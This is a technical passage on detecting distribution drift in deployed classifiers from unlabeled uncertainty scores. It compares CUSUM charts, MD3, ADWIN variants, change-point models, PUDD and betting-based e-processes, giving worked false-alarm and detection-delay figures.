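|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 338 | 3.4 days | 8.3 batches |
| 5 | 938 | 9.4 days | 10.3 batches |
| 8.65 | 36,600 | 1 year | 17.6 batches |
| 10.95 | 365,500 | 10 years | 22.2 batches |

With h = 5, a common textbook setting, this classifier's operators would get a false alarm every nine or ten days. Raising h to 8.65 reduces that to one a year on average and adds only about seven batches to the detection delay. The delay is then 17.6 batches, or a little over four hours at 100 batches a day, during which the classifier makes about 88 predictions on the new type of input.

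The simpler formula, log(ARL0)/D, gives a delay of 13.7 batches for h = 5 and 21.0 for h = 8.65, both about 3.4 batches too high. It captures how the delay grows but leaves out a constant that matters at thresholds this low.

The CUSUM also detects the small change faster than the simple repairs from the previous section. Waiting for three exceedances in a row had a delay of 76 batches, compared with about 15 for a CUSUM with the same ARL0. The one-day sliding window with a Bonferroni correction took 47 batches. A CUSUM with the same 5% chance of a false alarm in a year takes 24 batches, with a threshold of about 11.6.

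With h = 8.65 and an ARL0 of one year, the chance of a false alarm within the first year is still about 63%, and half of all deployments would have one within about 253 days. In a simulation by SigmaXL, a maker of statistics software, a CUSUM with an ARL0 of 370 steps had a median time to false alarm of 255 steps.

The choice of k matters most when the real change is smaller than expected. Suppose the new input type makes up 2.5% of traffic, so z rises by only 0.5. With k = 0.5, the changed batches on average leave the sum unchanged, so it reaches 8.65 only through random variation, after about 96 batches. At 1.25% of traffic, the sum tends to fall even after the change, and an alarm takes about 1,040 batches, more than ten days.

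Setting k to 0.25 and h to 15.7 keeps ARL0 at one year and makes the chart much better at detecting small changes:

| Share of traffic from the new type | Rise in z | Delay with k = 0.5, h = 8.65 | Delay with k = 0.25, h = 15.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 18 batches | 22 batches |
| 2.5% | 0.5 | 96 batches | 59 batches |
| 1.25% | 0.25 | 1,040 batches | 284 batches |

Here the smaller allowance seems clearly better, as it detects the shift four batches later at 5% but more than seven days sooner at 1.25%. To cover a wide range of shifts, operators can run several CUSUMs with different allowances, but false alarms from all of them count towards the total.

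*Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (Xie, Moustakides and Xie, 2022) estimates the changed distribution from the most recent observations and uses the estimate in the log-likelihood ratio. As ARL0 becomes large, the detection delay approaches that of a CUSUM given the changed distribution in advance, provided the window is long enough for a good estimate but much shorter than the delay. With delays of 10 to 20 batches, the window can be only a few batches long, so the result is less reassuring here.

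### When scores do not follow a bell curve

If the healthy scores in the running example follow the beta distribution described earlier, their long tail of high values gives them a skewness of about 2.1, compared with 0 for a bell curve. Averaging 100 independent scores divides the skewness by ten, so batch means are much closer to a bell curve than individual scores are.

The remaining skewness still affects the tail, so a Shewhart limit that should give a false alarm every 1,000 batches would give one about every 450. The CUSUM is less affected because it averages over several batches, but its ARL0 at h = 5 still falls from 938 to roughly 670. At h = 8.65, the expected time between false alarms falls from a year to about seven months. Larger batches reduce the skewness further but allow fewer decisions a day.

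Another option is to transform each score before averaging. A rank transform replaces a score with the share of reference scores below it, then converts that share to the matching point on a bell curve. A score of 0.40 is higher than about 94% of healthy scores, so it becomes 1.55. Healthy scores then follow a bell curve closely, whatever their original shape, which makes Siegmund's formula more reliable. But the transform compresses high scores. If every input of the new type scored 0.40, the standardised batch mean would rise by 0.78 instead of 1, and the delay at h = 5 would grow from 10 batches to 16. The transform also needs a rule for breaking ties when many scores are identical, such as probabilities that software rounds to 1.

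A logit transform, log[u/(1 − u)], stretches both ends of the scale, so a change from 0.001 to 0.01 counts for as much as one from 0.40 to 0.87. This works well when a model becomes slightly less certain about predictions it used to make with near-total confidence. It works poorly for the new input type in the example, where the standardised rise is only 0.55 and the delay grows to about 32 batches. Scores of exactly 0 have no finite logit, so operators must set a minimum value, and the result can depend heavily on that choice.

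Counting scores above a cut-off avoids the problem of the distribution's shape, because each score becomes a yes or a no. Sibanda and Sibanda (2007), in *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, use a yes/no CUSUM to monitor low scores on a health check of newborn babies, and design it to detect a 50% rise in the odds of a low score. If p₀ is the share of scores above the cut-off in normal operation and p₁ is the share after the change the chart is designed to detect, each score above the cut-off adds log(p₁/p₀) to the CUSUM, and any other score adds log[(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)], which is negative.

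For the earlier cut-off of 0.40, p₀ is 6% and p₁ is 8.2%, so each high score adds 0.31 and each lower one subtracts 0.024. The KL divergence is 0.39 per batch of 100, compared with 0.5 for the batch mean under the bell-curve approximation, so counting high scores loses only about a fifth of the evidence. It would lose much more if the new inputs mostly scored just below the cut-off.

In theory, the most efficient method uses the likelihood ratio of the scores themselves. When a new type makes up 5% of the traffic, the ratio for a score x is 0.95 + 0.05r(x), where r(x) is how many times more common that score is among the new inputs than among healthy ones. A score that new inputs never produce subtracts only 0.05 from the sum of log ratios, while a score 20 times as common among them adds 0.67. However, r(x) is hard to obtain. Operators can estimate it from examples of a past failure, but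 a CUSUM built this way may detect a different failure slowly or miss it.

### Two tests on medical images

Two teams led by researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration tested CUSUMs on image data in 2024. Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, charted how unfamiliar the images were. They used a neural network's internal features to measure how similar each image was to the average training image, then averaged the similarities of 100 images each day for 60 simulated days. In the test on CT scans, 0 to 1% of the images showed the body from the wrong angle in the first month, and 3 to 5% did in the second.

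The CUSUM raised an alarm two days after the change. A chart with three-standard-deviation limits first raised one on day 34, slightly later than the CUSUM, but then stayed within its limits on most later days even though the change persisted. The CUSUM's clearer advantage was that its sum kept moving away from normal, which gives operators good reason to believe the first alarm. In a similar test on chest X-rays, where the share of other kinds of image rose to between 2 and 4%, the CUSUM detected the change on the day it began.

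The charts needed no labels for the incoming images, but the team trained the networks behind them on labeled images. For the CT scans, the training data included examples of the wrong angles. That makes the CT test easier than real monitoring, where developers usually don't know in advance what kind of unfamiliar input will come next. The chest X-ray test is more realistic in this respect, because the team trained its network only on chest X-rays labeled healthy or abnormal.

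Prathapan, Samala and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models*, charted a breast-cancer classifier's specificity, the share of cancer-free exams it correctly clears. Calculating this requires labels that show which exams are cancer-free. Each simulated run had 60 days of 100 original exams each, followed by 60 days of exams processed with a noise-reducing filter. The filter raised the daily specificity from 0.837 to 0.876, about 1.6 standard deviations, so the CUSUM had to detect an improvement.

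Over 1,000 runs with k = 0.5, a threshold of 4 gave an average delay of 3.1 days and a false alarm every 285 days. Raising the threshold to 5 increased the delay to 4.1 days and the time between false alarms to 990 days. One extra day of delay made false alarms more than three times rarer, much as the logarithmic rule implies. If the daily figures followed a bell curve, a two-sided CUSUM with a threshold of 5 would give a false alarm about every 465 days, roughly twice as often as observed. The difference may arise because each run drew its exams without repetition from one fixed pool, which makes the daily figures balance out more than they would in a real clinic.

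## How do detectors built on a classifier's margin or confidence work?

Besides control charts, there are detectors from research on data streams, which studies classifiers that process data as it arrives. These detectors were developed mainly to decide when to retrain a model. Most monitor the error rate and therefore need labels. *ADWIN-U* (Assis and Souza) cites a review in which 85% of the methods were supervised, 12% were semi-supervised and 3% worked without labels.

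### Margin density (MD3)

*On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2017) proposed margin density drift detection (MD3), which needs labels only after an alarm. MD3 tracks the share of inputs that fall close to the classifier's decision boundary, where mistakes are most likely. Earlier detectors compared the whole distribution of a classifier's confidence with a reference, so they also reacted when very confident predictions became slightly less confident. MD3 responds to such changes only if they move inputs into or out of the region around the boundary.

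This region, the margin, has an exact definition for a linear support vector machine (SVM). An SVM computes w·x + b for an input x, where training determines the weights w and the offset b, and the sign of the result decides between two classes. The margin contains every input with

|w·x + b| ≤ 1

which is a strip of width 2/‖w‖ around the boundary. Training makes the strip as wide as possible while letting only a few examples fall inside it.

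For a two-class model that outputs probabilities, an input counts as inside the margin if the two probabilities differ by no more than a cut-off, typically 0.5. At that cut-off, the top-class probability is at most 0.75, so the uncertainty score is at least 0.25. In this form, MD3 tracks the share of uncertainty scores above a cut-off, a statistic also used in the windowed tests.

Decision trees often output a class without a useful probability, so Sethi and Kantardzic train 20 trees, each on a random half of the features, and apply the same cut-off to their average prediction. If some features change, the trees that use them start to give different predictions from the others, and more inputs fall inside the margin.

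Let Sₜ be 1 if input t is inside the margin and 0 if it is outside. MD3 updates the share after every input:

MDₜ = (1 − 1/N) × MDₜ₋₁ + (1/N) × Sₜ

MD3 tracks the margin share with an EWMA that gives the newest input a weight of 1/N. Its reference values come from cross-validation on the training data. The developers divide the data into, say, five parts, train on four, measure the margin share and the accuracy on the fifth, and repeat until each part has served as the test set. The five results give a mean and a standard deviation σ for each quantity. MD3 raises an alarm when the running share is more than θσ above or below its cross-validation mean. Sethi and Kantardzic suggest values of θ from 0 to 3 and use 2 in their experiments.

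After an alarm, the operators obtain labels for the next N inputs. If accuracy on these inputs is more than θ standard deviations below its reference value, they retrain the classifier on them and compute a new reference. Otherwise, they discard the labels and keep the old classifier and reference. A harmless change that keeps the share outside its limits could therefore trigger repeated requests for labels.

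A θ of 2 does not correspond to any particular false-alarm rate, because the standard deviation comes from parts of the training data, while the spread of the running share depends on N. Suppose the operators in the running example count scores above 0.40, about 6% of healthy scores, and set N to 1,000. If each part holds 2,000 inputs, the limits are 1.1 percentage points either side of the healthy share, and healthy traffic would cross them about twice a day. The new input type, at 5% of traffic, raises the share by 2.2 points and would trigger an alarm after about seven batches. If each part holds only 200 inputs, the limits are 3.4 points either side, so false alarms practically disappear, but the same change takes about two days to detect. Ackerman, Dube and Farchi (2020) also remark in *Sequential drift detection in deep learning classifiers* that MD3 does not seem to control its false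 positives.

The original experiments compared MD3 with a detector that monitors accuracy using every label, and with one that measures the distance between old and new feature distributions. In a small synthetic test, two shifts of equal size produced the same feature distance, 0.58. The shift that moved inputs away from the SVM's boundary left the error rate unchanged and changed the margin share by only 0.04. The shift that moved inputs towards the boundary raised the error rate by 5 percentage points and the margin share by 0.42.

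The method also failed badly in one case in the same test. When all the features changed together, the SVM's error rate rose by 50 percentage points, but the margin share changed by only 5. Many inputs had landed far on the wrong side of the boundary, so the classifier misclassified them with high confidence. Sethi and Kantardzic consider such changes rare and leave them to methods that detect unfamiliar inputs.

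They then shuffled a quarter of the features for one class in six ordinary data sets, starting at the midpoint of each. Shuffling the most informative features reduced accuracy, and MD3 detected the change in all six data sets, with one false alarm. Shuffling the least informative features had little effect on accuracy, and MD3 raised no alarms, while the feature-distance detector raised 12. In these experiments, a false alarm is one that the labels did not confirm, even if the inputs had changed.

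On four streams of spam, phishing and network-intrusion data, MD3 with an SVM reached accuracies of 87% to 93%, close to the 90% to 93% reached by the detector that used every label. It requested labels for about 11% of the inputs on average. The results depended on the type of classifier. With a logistic regression trained to use as few features as possible, MD3 raised no alarm on the phishing stream, where the accuracy-based detector found two changes. When a classifier uses so few features, there is little disagreement between them for MD3 to detect.

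These results were encouraging for 2017, but the longest stream had 48,842 inputs, which is less than five days of traffic in the running example. The results therefore provide hardly any evidence about false alarms over months of use.

### ADWIN's variable window

ADWIN (adaptive windowing), which Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà published in 2007, doesn't need the healthy reference and fixed N that MD3 needs. It keeps a window of recent numbers that grows for as long as they look alike. After each new number, it considers every way of splitting the window into an older part of n₁ numbers and a newer part of n₂. If the means of the two parts differ by at least ε for any split, it raises an alarm and drops the oldest numbers until the means differ by less than ε for every split.

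Assis and Souza give the bound as

ε = √[(2σ²/m) × ln(2n/δ)] + (2/(3m)) × ln(2n/δ)

where n = n₁ + n₂, σ² is the variance of the numbers in the window, and δ is the confidence setting, often 0.002. They call m the harmonic mean of n₁ and n₂. The calculations here use half of that, m = 1/(1/n₁ + 1/n₂), because σ²/m is then the variance of the difference between two independent means.

Suppose the window in the running example holds 10,000 healthy scores with a mean of 0.100, followed by 600 scores with a mean of 0.160, because the new input type makes up 20% of traffic. If the variance is still 0.0225, then m is 566, the logarithm is 16.2, and

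ε = 0.036 + 0.019 = 0.055

The means differ by 0.060, so ADWIN raises an alarm and starts to drop the old scores. One batch earlier, with only 500 changed scores, the threshold ε was 0.062, so ADWIN kept the whole window.

With the new type at 5% of traffic, the means differ by 0.015 and ADWIN needs about 90 batches to detect the change. A CUSUM that averages one false alarm a year detects this change in 18 batches and the larger one in about three. ADWIN is slower because it is not given the healthy mean and its bound holds for any distribution of values between 0 and 1. In the example, ε was 8.7 standard deviations of the difference between the two means.

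The n inside the logarithm works like a Bonferroni correction. It divides δ among all the possible splits, so for independent data, the chance of a false alarm at any one check is at most about δ. But ADWIN checks after every input. With 10,000 checks a day and δ = 0.002, the bound alone would allow up to 20 false alarms a day. The real number is far lower, because the bound is so loose and consecutive checks share nearly all their data, but the formula does not give that number.

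An ADWIN alarm ends quickly, like an alarm from any detector with a moving reference, so operators who miss it can't rely on a later alarm for the same change.

To save memory and computation on long windows, ADWIN groups the scores into buckets whose sizes double (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on). It stores a summary of each bucket rather than every score, and tests only the splits between buckets rather than every split. Its memory use grows with the logarithm of the window length, so a window of a million scores needs only about 20 bucket sizes.

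### Two ways to run ADWIN without labels

Most researchers have fed ADWIN a classifier's errors, which requires labels. In *Detecting Concept Drift With Neural Network Model Uncertainty*, Baier, Schlör and colleagues (2021) feed it an uncertainty score instead, and call the method Uncertainty Drift Detection (UDD). They argue that a network's output probabilities can be misleadingly high for unfamiliar inputs, so they use Monte Carlo dropout. For classification, they run each input through the network 50 times, randomly switching off some of its units on each pass. The uncertainty score is the entropy of the class probabilities averaged over the passes.

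When ADWIN raises an alarm, UDD requests labels for the most recent inputs (1% of the stream) and retrains the network on these and the original training data. The published algorithm does not clear ADWIN's window after retraining. If the new network is more confident than the old one, the mean score falls, which could trigger a false alarm.

Baier and colleagues adjust ADWIN's sensitivity until the detector raises one alarm on validation data, which make up 10% of the stream. If the initial setting raises no alarm, they assume that the validation data contain no drift and use the default of 0.002. But any alarm on validation data without drift is false, so this procedure can tune the detector to raise false alarms. In a year-long stream, the validation data would cover 36.5 days, and if they contained no drift, the target would be about one false alarm every 36.5 days.

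Baier and colleagues compared UDD with retraining at random times, retraining at regular intervals, and a KS test on every input feature, using two synthetic and ten real data sets. They allowed every method the same number of retrainings, so that none could gain an advantage by using more labels. They report that UDD performed best overall. They also argue that UDD should react less to harmless changes than a test on the inputs, because a change in a feature that the network does not use does not affect its uncertainty. They acknowledge that UDD, like other label-free methods, cannot detect a change that affects only the correct labels.

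Dropout is only one way to measure a network's uncertainty. *An Empirical Study of Uncertainty Estimation Techniques for Detecting Drift* (2023) tests how much the choice of method affects drift detection by pairing ADWIN with four estimation methods and a simpler baseline.

ADWIN-U, the detector that Assis and Souza propose, feeds ADWIN a simple statistic of each input's own features. One option is skewness, which measures how lopsided a set of numbers is:

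g₁ = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)³ / (nσ³)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the features of a single input, and x̄ and σ are their mean and standard deviation. An input with the features 1, 1, 1 and 5 has a skewness of 1.15. Kurtosis uses the fourth power instead of the third and measures the influence of extreme values. ADWIN-U can put all the values in one window or keep a separate window for each class the model predicts. An alarm in any window resets them all and triggers a request for recent labels to retrain the model.

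Assis and Souza compared ten feature statistics with the model's top-class probability on ten real data sets. With a window per class, skewness and kurtosis led to the most accurate models, with average ranks of 2.95 and 3.00 out of 11. The top-class probability came fourth, with 5.85. With a single window, it came last and the geometric mean of the features came first. On a measure that rewards both accuracy and requesting few labels, kurtosis came first with a window per class, and the top-class probability came last.

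This is indirect evidence against relying on confidence alone, because the experiment measured the accuracy of a model that retrains after each alarm. A well-timed alarm can still lead to low accuracy if the model retrains on unhelpful data. On a set of gas-sensor readings, a model that retrained after alarms from the top-class probability reached 26% accuracy, while one that never retrained reached 56%. When the detector monitored the mean of the features instead, accuracy on four of the ten data sets exactly matched that of the model that never retrained, presumably because no alarm sounded.

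Skewness and kurtosis do not depend on which features the classifier uses, so they can react to the harmless changes that MD3 and UDD are designed to ignore. When features have different units, such as a price and an age, the result also depends on the choice of units. Keeping a window per class causes problems when there are many classes. On a dataset with 40 classes, most of them missing from the initial training data, using kurtosis led to an accuracy of 19%, compared with 49% without any retraining.

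### The change-point model

ADWIN's bound is cautious partly because it has to hold for any distribution. The change-point model from the section on windowed tests, published by Gordon Ross and Niall Adams in 2012, also tests every split but uses simulation to set its limit. Ackerman, Dube and Farchi describe the procedure in detail and apply it to distances between a neural network's internal features. The procedure works just as well on batch means of an uncertainty score.

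After t observations, the model splits the history at each point k and computes a two-sample statistic Wₖ,ₜ that measures how much the part before the split differs from the part after it. This can be the KS statistic or a related one, such as Cramér-von Mises, which adds up the squared gaps between the two cumulative curves. The model puts the statistics for different splits on a common scale and keeps the largest:

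Wₜ = maxₖ Wₖ,ₜ

The detector raises an alarm if Wₜ exceeds a limit hₜ. The split with the largest statistic also estimates when the change began.

For the ten batches in the control-chart example, a simplified statistic is the difference between the means before and after a split, divided by the standard deviation of that difference. It is 1.66 for a split after batch 2, 1.86 after batch 3, and 1.77 after batch 5. The largest value is at batch 3, where the healthy batches end. But 1.86 is unremarkable as the largest value from nine possible splits, so no sensible limit would trigger an alarm. The CUSUM did raise an alarm on these data because it was given the healthy mean in advance, while the change-point model had to estimate it from three batches. With 100 healthy batches followed by ten changed ones, the statistic would be about 3.0 on average.

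The limits hₜ come from simulating unchanged data. Their defining condition is

P(Wₜ > hₜ | no change and no earlier alarm) = α

at every step t. The limit rises over time because a longer history has more splits, which tends to increase the largest statistic. With the risk fixed at α per step, ARL0 is 1/α. For one false alarm a year on average in the running example, α would be 1 in 36,500.

The simulated limits work for scores with any distribution if the statistic depends only on the ranks of the observations, as the KS and Cramér-von Mises statistics do. Many tied scores would make the limits inaccurate, but batch means rarely tie. The drawback is that the model has to keep its whole history and test more splits at every step. A year of batch means is 36,500 numbers, which is easy to store. A year of individual scores is 3.65 million, and testing every split after each new score would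 be very slow.

Ackerman, Dube and Farchi chose the model because it controls false alarms at each step, a property they consider rare among drift detectors. They note that other methods often report success on streams too short to show whether false alarms would be tolerable in use. A detector with a false alarm every 100 observations might do well in a short test, but most of its alarms would be false in a deployment where real changes are rare.

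### PUDD and its need for labels

PUDD, a detector based on an index of prediction uncertainty, needs the true label of every input before it can raise an alarm. Its name suggests otherwise, and *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) groups it with UDD as a method that monitors predictive uncertainty. But Lu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Early Concept Drift Detection via Prediction Uncertainty*, define the index for input i as

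uᵢ = 1 − f_yᵢ(xᵢ)

where yᵢ is the true class and f_yᵢ(xᵢ) is the probability the classifier gives it. For a prediction with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the ordinary uncertainty score is always 0.3. The PUDD index is 0.3 if the first class is correct, 0.8 if the second is, and 0.9 if the third is. If labels arrive three weeks late, so does the index.

PUDD is designed to improve on detectors that monitor the error rate, which need the same labels. It puts all past wrong predictions into one bucket and uses a clustering algorithm to divide the correct ones into several others by their index values, keeping enough predictions in each bucket for a chi-squared test. This test measures whether two sets of counts differ by more than chance would explain. PUDD splits the data since the last alarm at every boundary between chunks, compares the bucket counts before and after each split, and raises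 an alarm if the smallest p-value falls below a threshold. It then discards the data from before the change, and the classifier retrains on recent data.

Suppose 1,000 older predictions contain 800 correct and confident ones, 100 correct but uncertain ones, and 100 errors. Among 1,000 newer predictions, the counts are 600, 300 and 100. The error rate is 10% both times, so a detector that monitors the error rate misses the change. PUDD detects it because the chi-squared statistic for the three buckets is 129, far above the threshold of 5.99 at the 5% significance level. Lu and colleagues prove that the bucket shares can change while the error rate stays constant.

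An extended version of the paper (2024) considers a case where the inputs stay the same and only their correct labels change. If the classifier loses as many correct answers as it gains, its error rate does not change. A score computed without labels cannot change either, but the PUDD index can, because it uses the labels.

Lu and colleagues also prove that if the bucket shares are identical in two windows, the error rates are too, because the share of the error bucket is the error rate. But a test on several buckets can miss a change that a test on one would find, so their conclusion that detectors based on the error rate will fail whenever the index does is too strong. If the newer counts were 773, 97 and 130, the error rate would have risen from 10% to 13%. A chi-squared test on errors alone gives 4.42, above its 5% threshold of 3.84. A test on all three buckets also gives 4.42, but its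 threshold is 5.99, so it doesn't detect the change.

The experiments compared PUDD with seven established detectors, including ADWIN and the Page-Hinkley test, on eight data sets with three types of classifier. PUDD gave the highest accuracy in 17 of 24 combinations when the classifiers learned continuously, and in 15 when they trained only at the start and after alarms. But these totals count a win by any of three versions of PUDD, with p-value thresholds of 0.1, 0.001 and 0.00001, while each of the other detectors had only one version. The strictest version won 8 of 24 combinations in each setting, and the others won fewer. Against five more recent methods, PUDD came first on seven of the eight data sets. On the eighth, a set of airline data, PUDD reached 64.6% and the best competitor reached 70.0%.

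These figures are all accuracies of retrained classifiers, so they do not show how often PUDD raised false alarms. Lu and colleagues state that the threshold limits the false-alarm rate of each comparison and that they do not correct for making many comparisons. PUDD therefore searches over splits much as the change-point model does, but without making its threshold stricter to account for the search.

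Replacing the true class with the predicted one would turn the index into 1 minus the top-class probability, which needs no labels. But the method could then no longer fill the error bucket, and the proofs would no longer apply. It would become a chi-squared test on an ordinary uncertainty score.

### Labels, memory, tuning and guarantees

Except for the change-point model, the detectors that need no labels to raise an alarm still use them afterwards to confirm the change or retrain the model. The change-point model only raises an alarm and estimates when the change began.

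| Detector | Labels needed for an alarm | Memory | Settings to choose | Limit on false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MD3 | None | One running share and the reference values | Margin cut-off, N and θ | None |
| UDD | None | A compressed window | Uncertainty estimate and δ | About δ at each check |
| ADWIN-U | None | One or more compressed windows | Feature statistic, number of windows and δ | About δ at each check, for each window |
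| Change-point model | None | The whole history | Two-sample test and ARL0 | The chosen ARL0 |
| PUDD | Every label | All index values since the last alarm | Number of buckets and p-value threshold | Each single comparison only |

For the running example, the change-point model on batch means is the only one of the five that lets operators choose how often to expect a false alarm. It is also a reasonable choice when they have no reference period they trust. If they have one, a CUSUM detects small changes sooner and stores only one number.

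The limits in the last column assume independent observations. Assis and Souza used Elec2, as did Lu and colleagues, and Prati and de Faria found about nine times the expected variance on that electricity stream. If uncertainty scores had the same excess variance, ADWIN's margin in the numerical example would shrink from 8.7 standard deviations to 2.9, and with thousands of splits to test, false alarms could become common.

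## Can false alarms be bounded over a deployment with no end date?

False alarms can be bounded in two ways over a deployment with no end date. Operators can limit how often they occur by choosing an ARL0, the average run length before a false alarm, for a CUSUM or a change-point model. They can also limit the probability that a false alarm ever occurs, however long the monitoring lasts.

The two drift apart as time passes. If the time to a false alarm follows a roughly exponential distribution, an ARL0 of A years gives a chance of 1 − e^(−t/A) of at least one false alarm within t years:

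| Length of deployment | ARL0 of 1 year | ARL0 of 20 years | At most 5% ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 8% | 0.4% | at most 5% |
| 1 year | 63% | 5% | at most 5% |
| 5 years | 99% | 22% | at most 5% |
| 10 years | over 99.9% | 39% | at most 5% |

The operators of one model may accept one false alarm a year, but a company that runs the same monitor in 100 hospitals would have to investigate about 100 a year. With the 5% limit, the company should expect at most five of those hospitals ever to have a false alarm. A monitor with any finite ARL0 will eventually raise a false alarm, so raising the ARL0 only delays it.

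A Bonferroni correction can meet the stricter limit if later tests get smaller shares of the total false-alarm probability, δ. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2022) considers giving test i a share of 6δ/(π²i²), because these shares add up to δ over infinitely many tests. With one test a day and a total of 5%, the alarm limit in the running example rises to 5.0 standard deviations after a year and 5.9 after ten years. The new input type at 5% of traffic moves the daily mean by ten standard deviations, so the test would still detect it on the first full day. But the correction still relies on the far tail of the bell curve, and each test ignores the evidence from earlier days. In the paper's simulation, a bound based on betting was tighter than a bell-curve bound with this correction at every sample size tested.

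### Betting against no change

Imagine a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the scores have risen. Before each score, the gambler chooses a bet size λ. After the score u arrives, the wealth becomes

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ × [1 + λₜ(uₜ − 0.10)]

where 0.10 is the healthy mean. For scores between 0 and 1, λ can lie anywhere from 0 to 10, since at λ = 10 a score of 0 takes the whole stake and nothing more. While the stream is healthy, the expected value of the factor in brackets is exactly 1, whatever the shape of the distribution. The bets are fair, and the gambler has no reason to expect a profit. Growing wealth is therefore evidence that the mean has risen.

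Here are six invented scores with λ = 2 throughout:

| Score | Factor | Wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.40 | 1.60 | 1.44 |
| 0.02 | 0.84 | 1.21 |
| 0.70 | 2.20 | 2.66 |
| 0.15 | 1.10 | 2.93 |
| 0.55 | 1.90 | 5.56 |

Jean Ville's inequality, from 1939, limits how often a gambler can get rich this way:

P(Wₜ ≥ 1/α at any time t) ≤ α

For α = 5%, the alarm sounds when the wealth reaches 20, which happens in at most 5% of healthy streams. To see why, suppose the gambler stops as soon as the wealth reaches 20. No stopping rule makes fair bets favourable, so the expected wealth at the stop is at most 1. If more than 5% of healthy streams reached 20, the expected wealth would be above 1. The wealth of 5.56 in the table is too low for an alarm, but at most 18% of healthy streams ever reach it.

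The wealth is an e-process, which *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) defines as a non-negative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 at any stopping time while nothing has changed. Ville's inequality applies to every e-process. An average of several e-processes is also an e-process, so operators who don't know how large a change to expect can split the initial stake among gamblers with different bet sizes.

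The bet size λ determines how fast the wealth grows after a change. For small bets, a rise of δ in the mean increases the logarithm of the wealth by about λδ − λ²σ²/2 per score, where σ is the standard deviation of the scores. Growth is fastest at λ = δ/σ², where it is δ²/(2σ²) per score. For the new input type at 5% of traffic, λ is 0.67 and the logarithm grows by about 0.005 per score, or 0.5 per batch, the same rate as for the CUSUM. A wealth of 20 triggers an alarm and has a logarithm of 3.0, so a change present from the first batch would take about six batches to detect.

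On healthy data, the same bet lowers the logarithm of the gambler's wealth by about 0.5 per batch, so after one healthy day the logarithm is about −50. After the change, the gambler must recover that loss before making any profit. The delay is then about 106 batches, and after a healthy year it would be about a year. Smaller bets lose less on healthy data but also win less after the change.

### What the guarantee assumes

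Ville's inequality holds without assuming a normal distribution or estimating the variance, but the bets must be fair on healthy data. This puts conditions on the scores, the healthy mean and the gambler.

The scores have to be bounded, at least from below, or one observation could make the wealth negative. One minus the top-class probability already lies between 0 and 1, and so does entropy once it is divided by its maximum. An out-of-distribution distance has no upper limit, so operators have to cap it or replace it with its rank among reference scores.

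The gambler has to fix each bet before seeing the score. A gambler who could choose λ afterwards would set it to 10 for every score above 0.10 and to 0 for the rest, and never lose. Operators break the same rule, less obviously, if they choose which score or cut-off to monitor after looking at the live data.

The healthy mean is the hardest condition to meet, because operators only have an estimate of it. The mean of one reference day has a standard deviation of 0.0015. If the true healthy mean is 0.1015 and the gambler bets against 0.1000, their wealth grows steadily. With the best bet size for that difference, the wealth reaches 20 after about 60,000 scores, or six days, and triggers a false alarm. Running the monitor longer makes this worse, because a monitor that runs forever eventually detects any error in its baseline.

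A safer choice is to bet against an upper limit for the healthy mean. Adding 2.33 standard deviations to the one-day estimate gives a limit of 0.1035. A limit set this way falls below the true mean only about 1% of the time, and that 1% counts towards the total chance of a false alarm. The bets are now fair or unfavourable at any healthy mean up to 0.1035. However, the margin by which the new input type exceeds the value bet against shrinks from 0.015 to 0.0115, so detecting a change present from the start takes ten batches instead of six.

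Finally, each score's expected value, given everything that came before it, has to stay at or below the assumed mean. Scores that come in runs break this condition even if their long-run average is right. If the variance of the batch means were nine times what independence implies, a gambler with λ = 0.67 would reach 20 on more than half of healthy streams instead of 5%.

### Confidence sequences

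Betting also produces intervals for the unknown mean of the scores. For every candidate mean m, a separate gambler bets that the true mean is higher than m, and m is ruled out once that gambler's wealth reaches 1/δ. If m is the true mean, the probability that this ever happens is at most δ. So with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the interval of remaining candidates always contains the true mean.

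One version has a simple formula. If z lies between 0 and 1 and has mean m, the expected value of exp[λ(z − m) − λ²/8] is at most 1, so these factors can serve as bets. Setting their product equal to 1/δ and solving for m gives a lower bound after t observations:

Lₜ = (Σ λᵢzᵢ)/(Σ λᵢ) − [ln(1/δ) + Σ λᵢ²/8]/(Σ λᵢ)

A confidence sequence is a series of such bounds that are all correct at once with the stated probability. It must be wider than an ordinary confidence interval, which is correct only at one sample size chosen in advance. For 10,000 observations and δ = 2.5%, the ordinary bound of this type lies 0.014 below the mean, while the bound valid at all times lies about 0.025 below it with the bet sizes that Podkopaev and Ramdas use. They found that bounds which adapt to the variance of the data are much tighter, which matters for errors and uncertainty scores because most of these values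 are close to zero.

### A test on the running risk

Podkopaev and Ramdas use these intervals to test whether a model has become worse by more than a chosen tolerance. They need true labels, at least for some inputs, though the labels can arrive late. The quantity they track is the running risk, the average expected loss over all inputs since monitoring began:

Rₜ = (1/t) Σᵢ₌₁ᵗ E[loss on input i]

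The loss can be 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, or any other bounded measure. From labeled data collected before release, the developers compute an upper bound U on the original risk. After release, they update a lower bound Lₜ on the running risk, and the alarm sounds when

Lₜ > U + ε

where ε is the tolerance. If U fails with a probability of at most δ/2 and Lₜ ever fails with a probability of at most δ/2, the chance of ever raising an alarm on a model that stays within the tolerance is at most δ. Using bounds on both sides also solves the problem of the estimated baseline, at a price. In one simulation, 1,000 labeled examples put U about 0.025 above the measured risk. If the measured error rate were 10% and the tolerance 5 percentage points, the lower bound would have to rise above 17.5%.

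The bound on false alarms holds however the data drift after release, as long as the developers use a confidence sequence that allows a changing mean. The tightest betting intervals assume a constant mean. In a test on handwritten digits, several kinds of image distortion left the model within its tolerance of 10 percentage points. Only shifting the digits sideways or up and down was consistently harmful, although to a person this looks like the mildest distortion. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, replace the labels with a second model's estimates of the errors.

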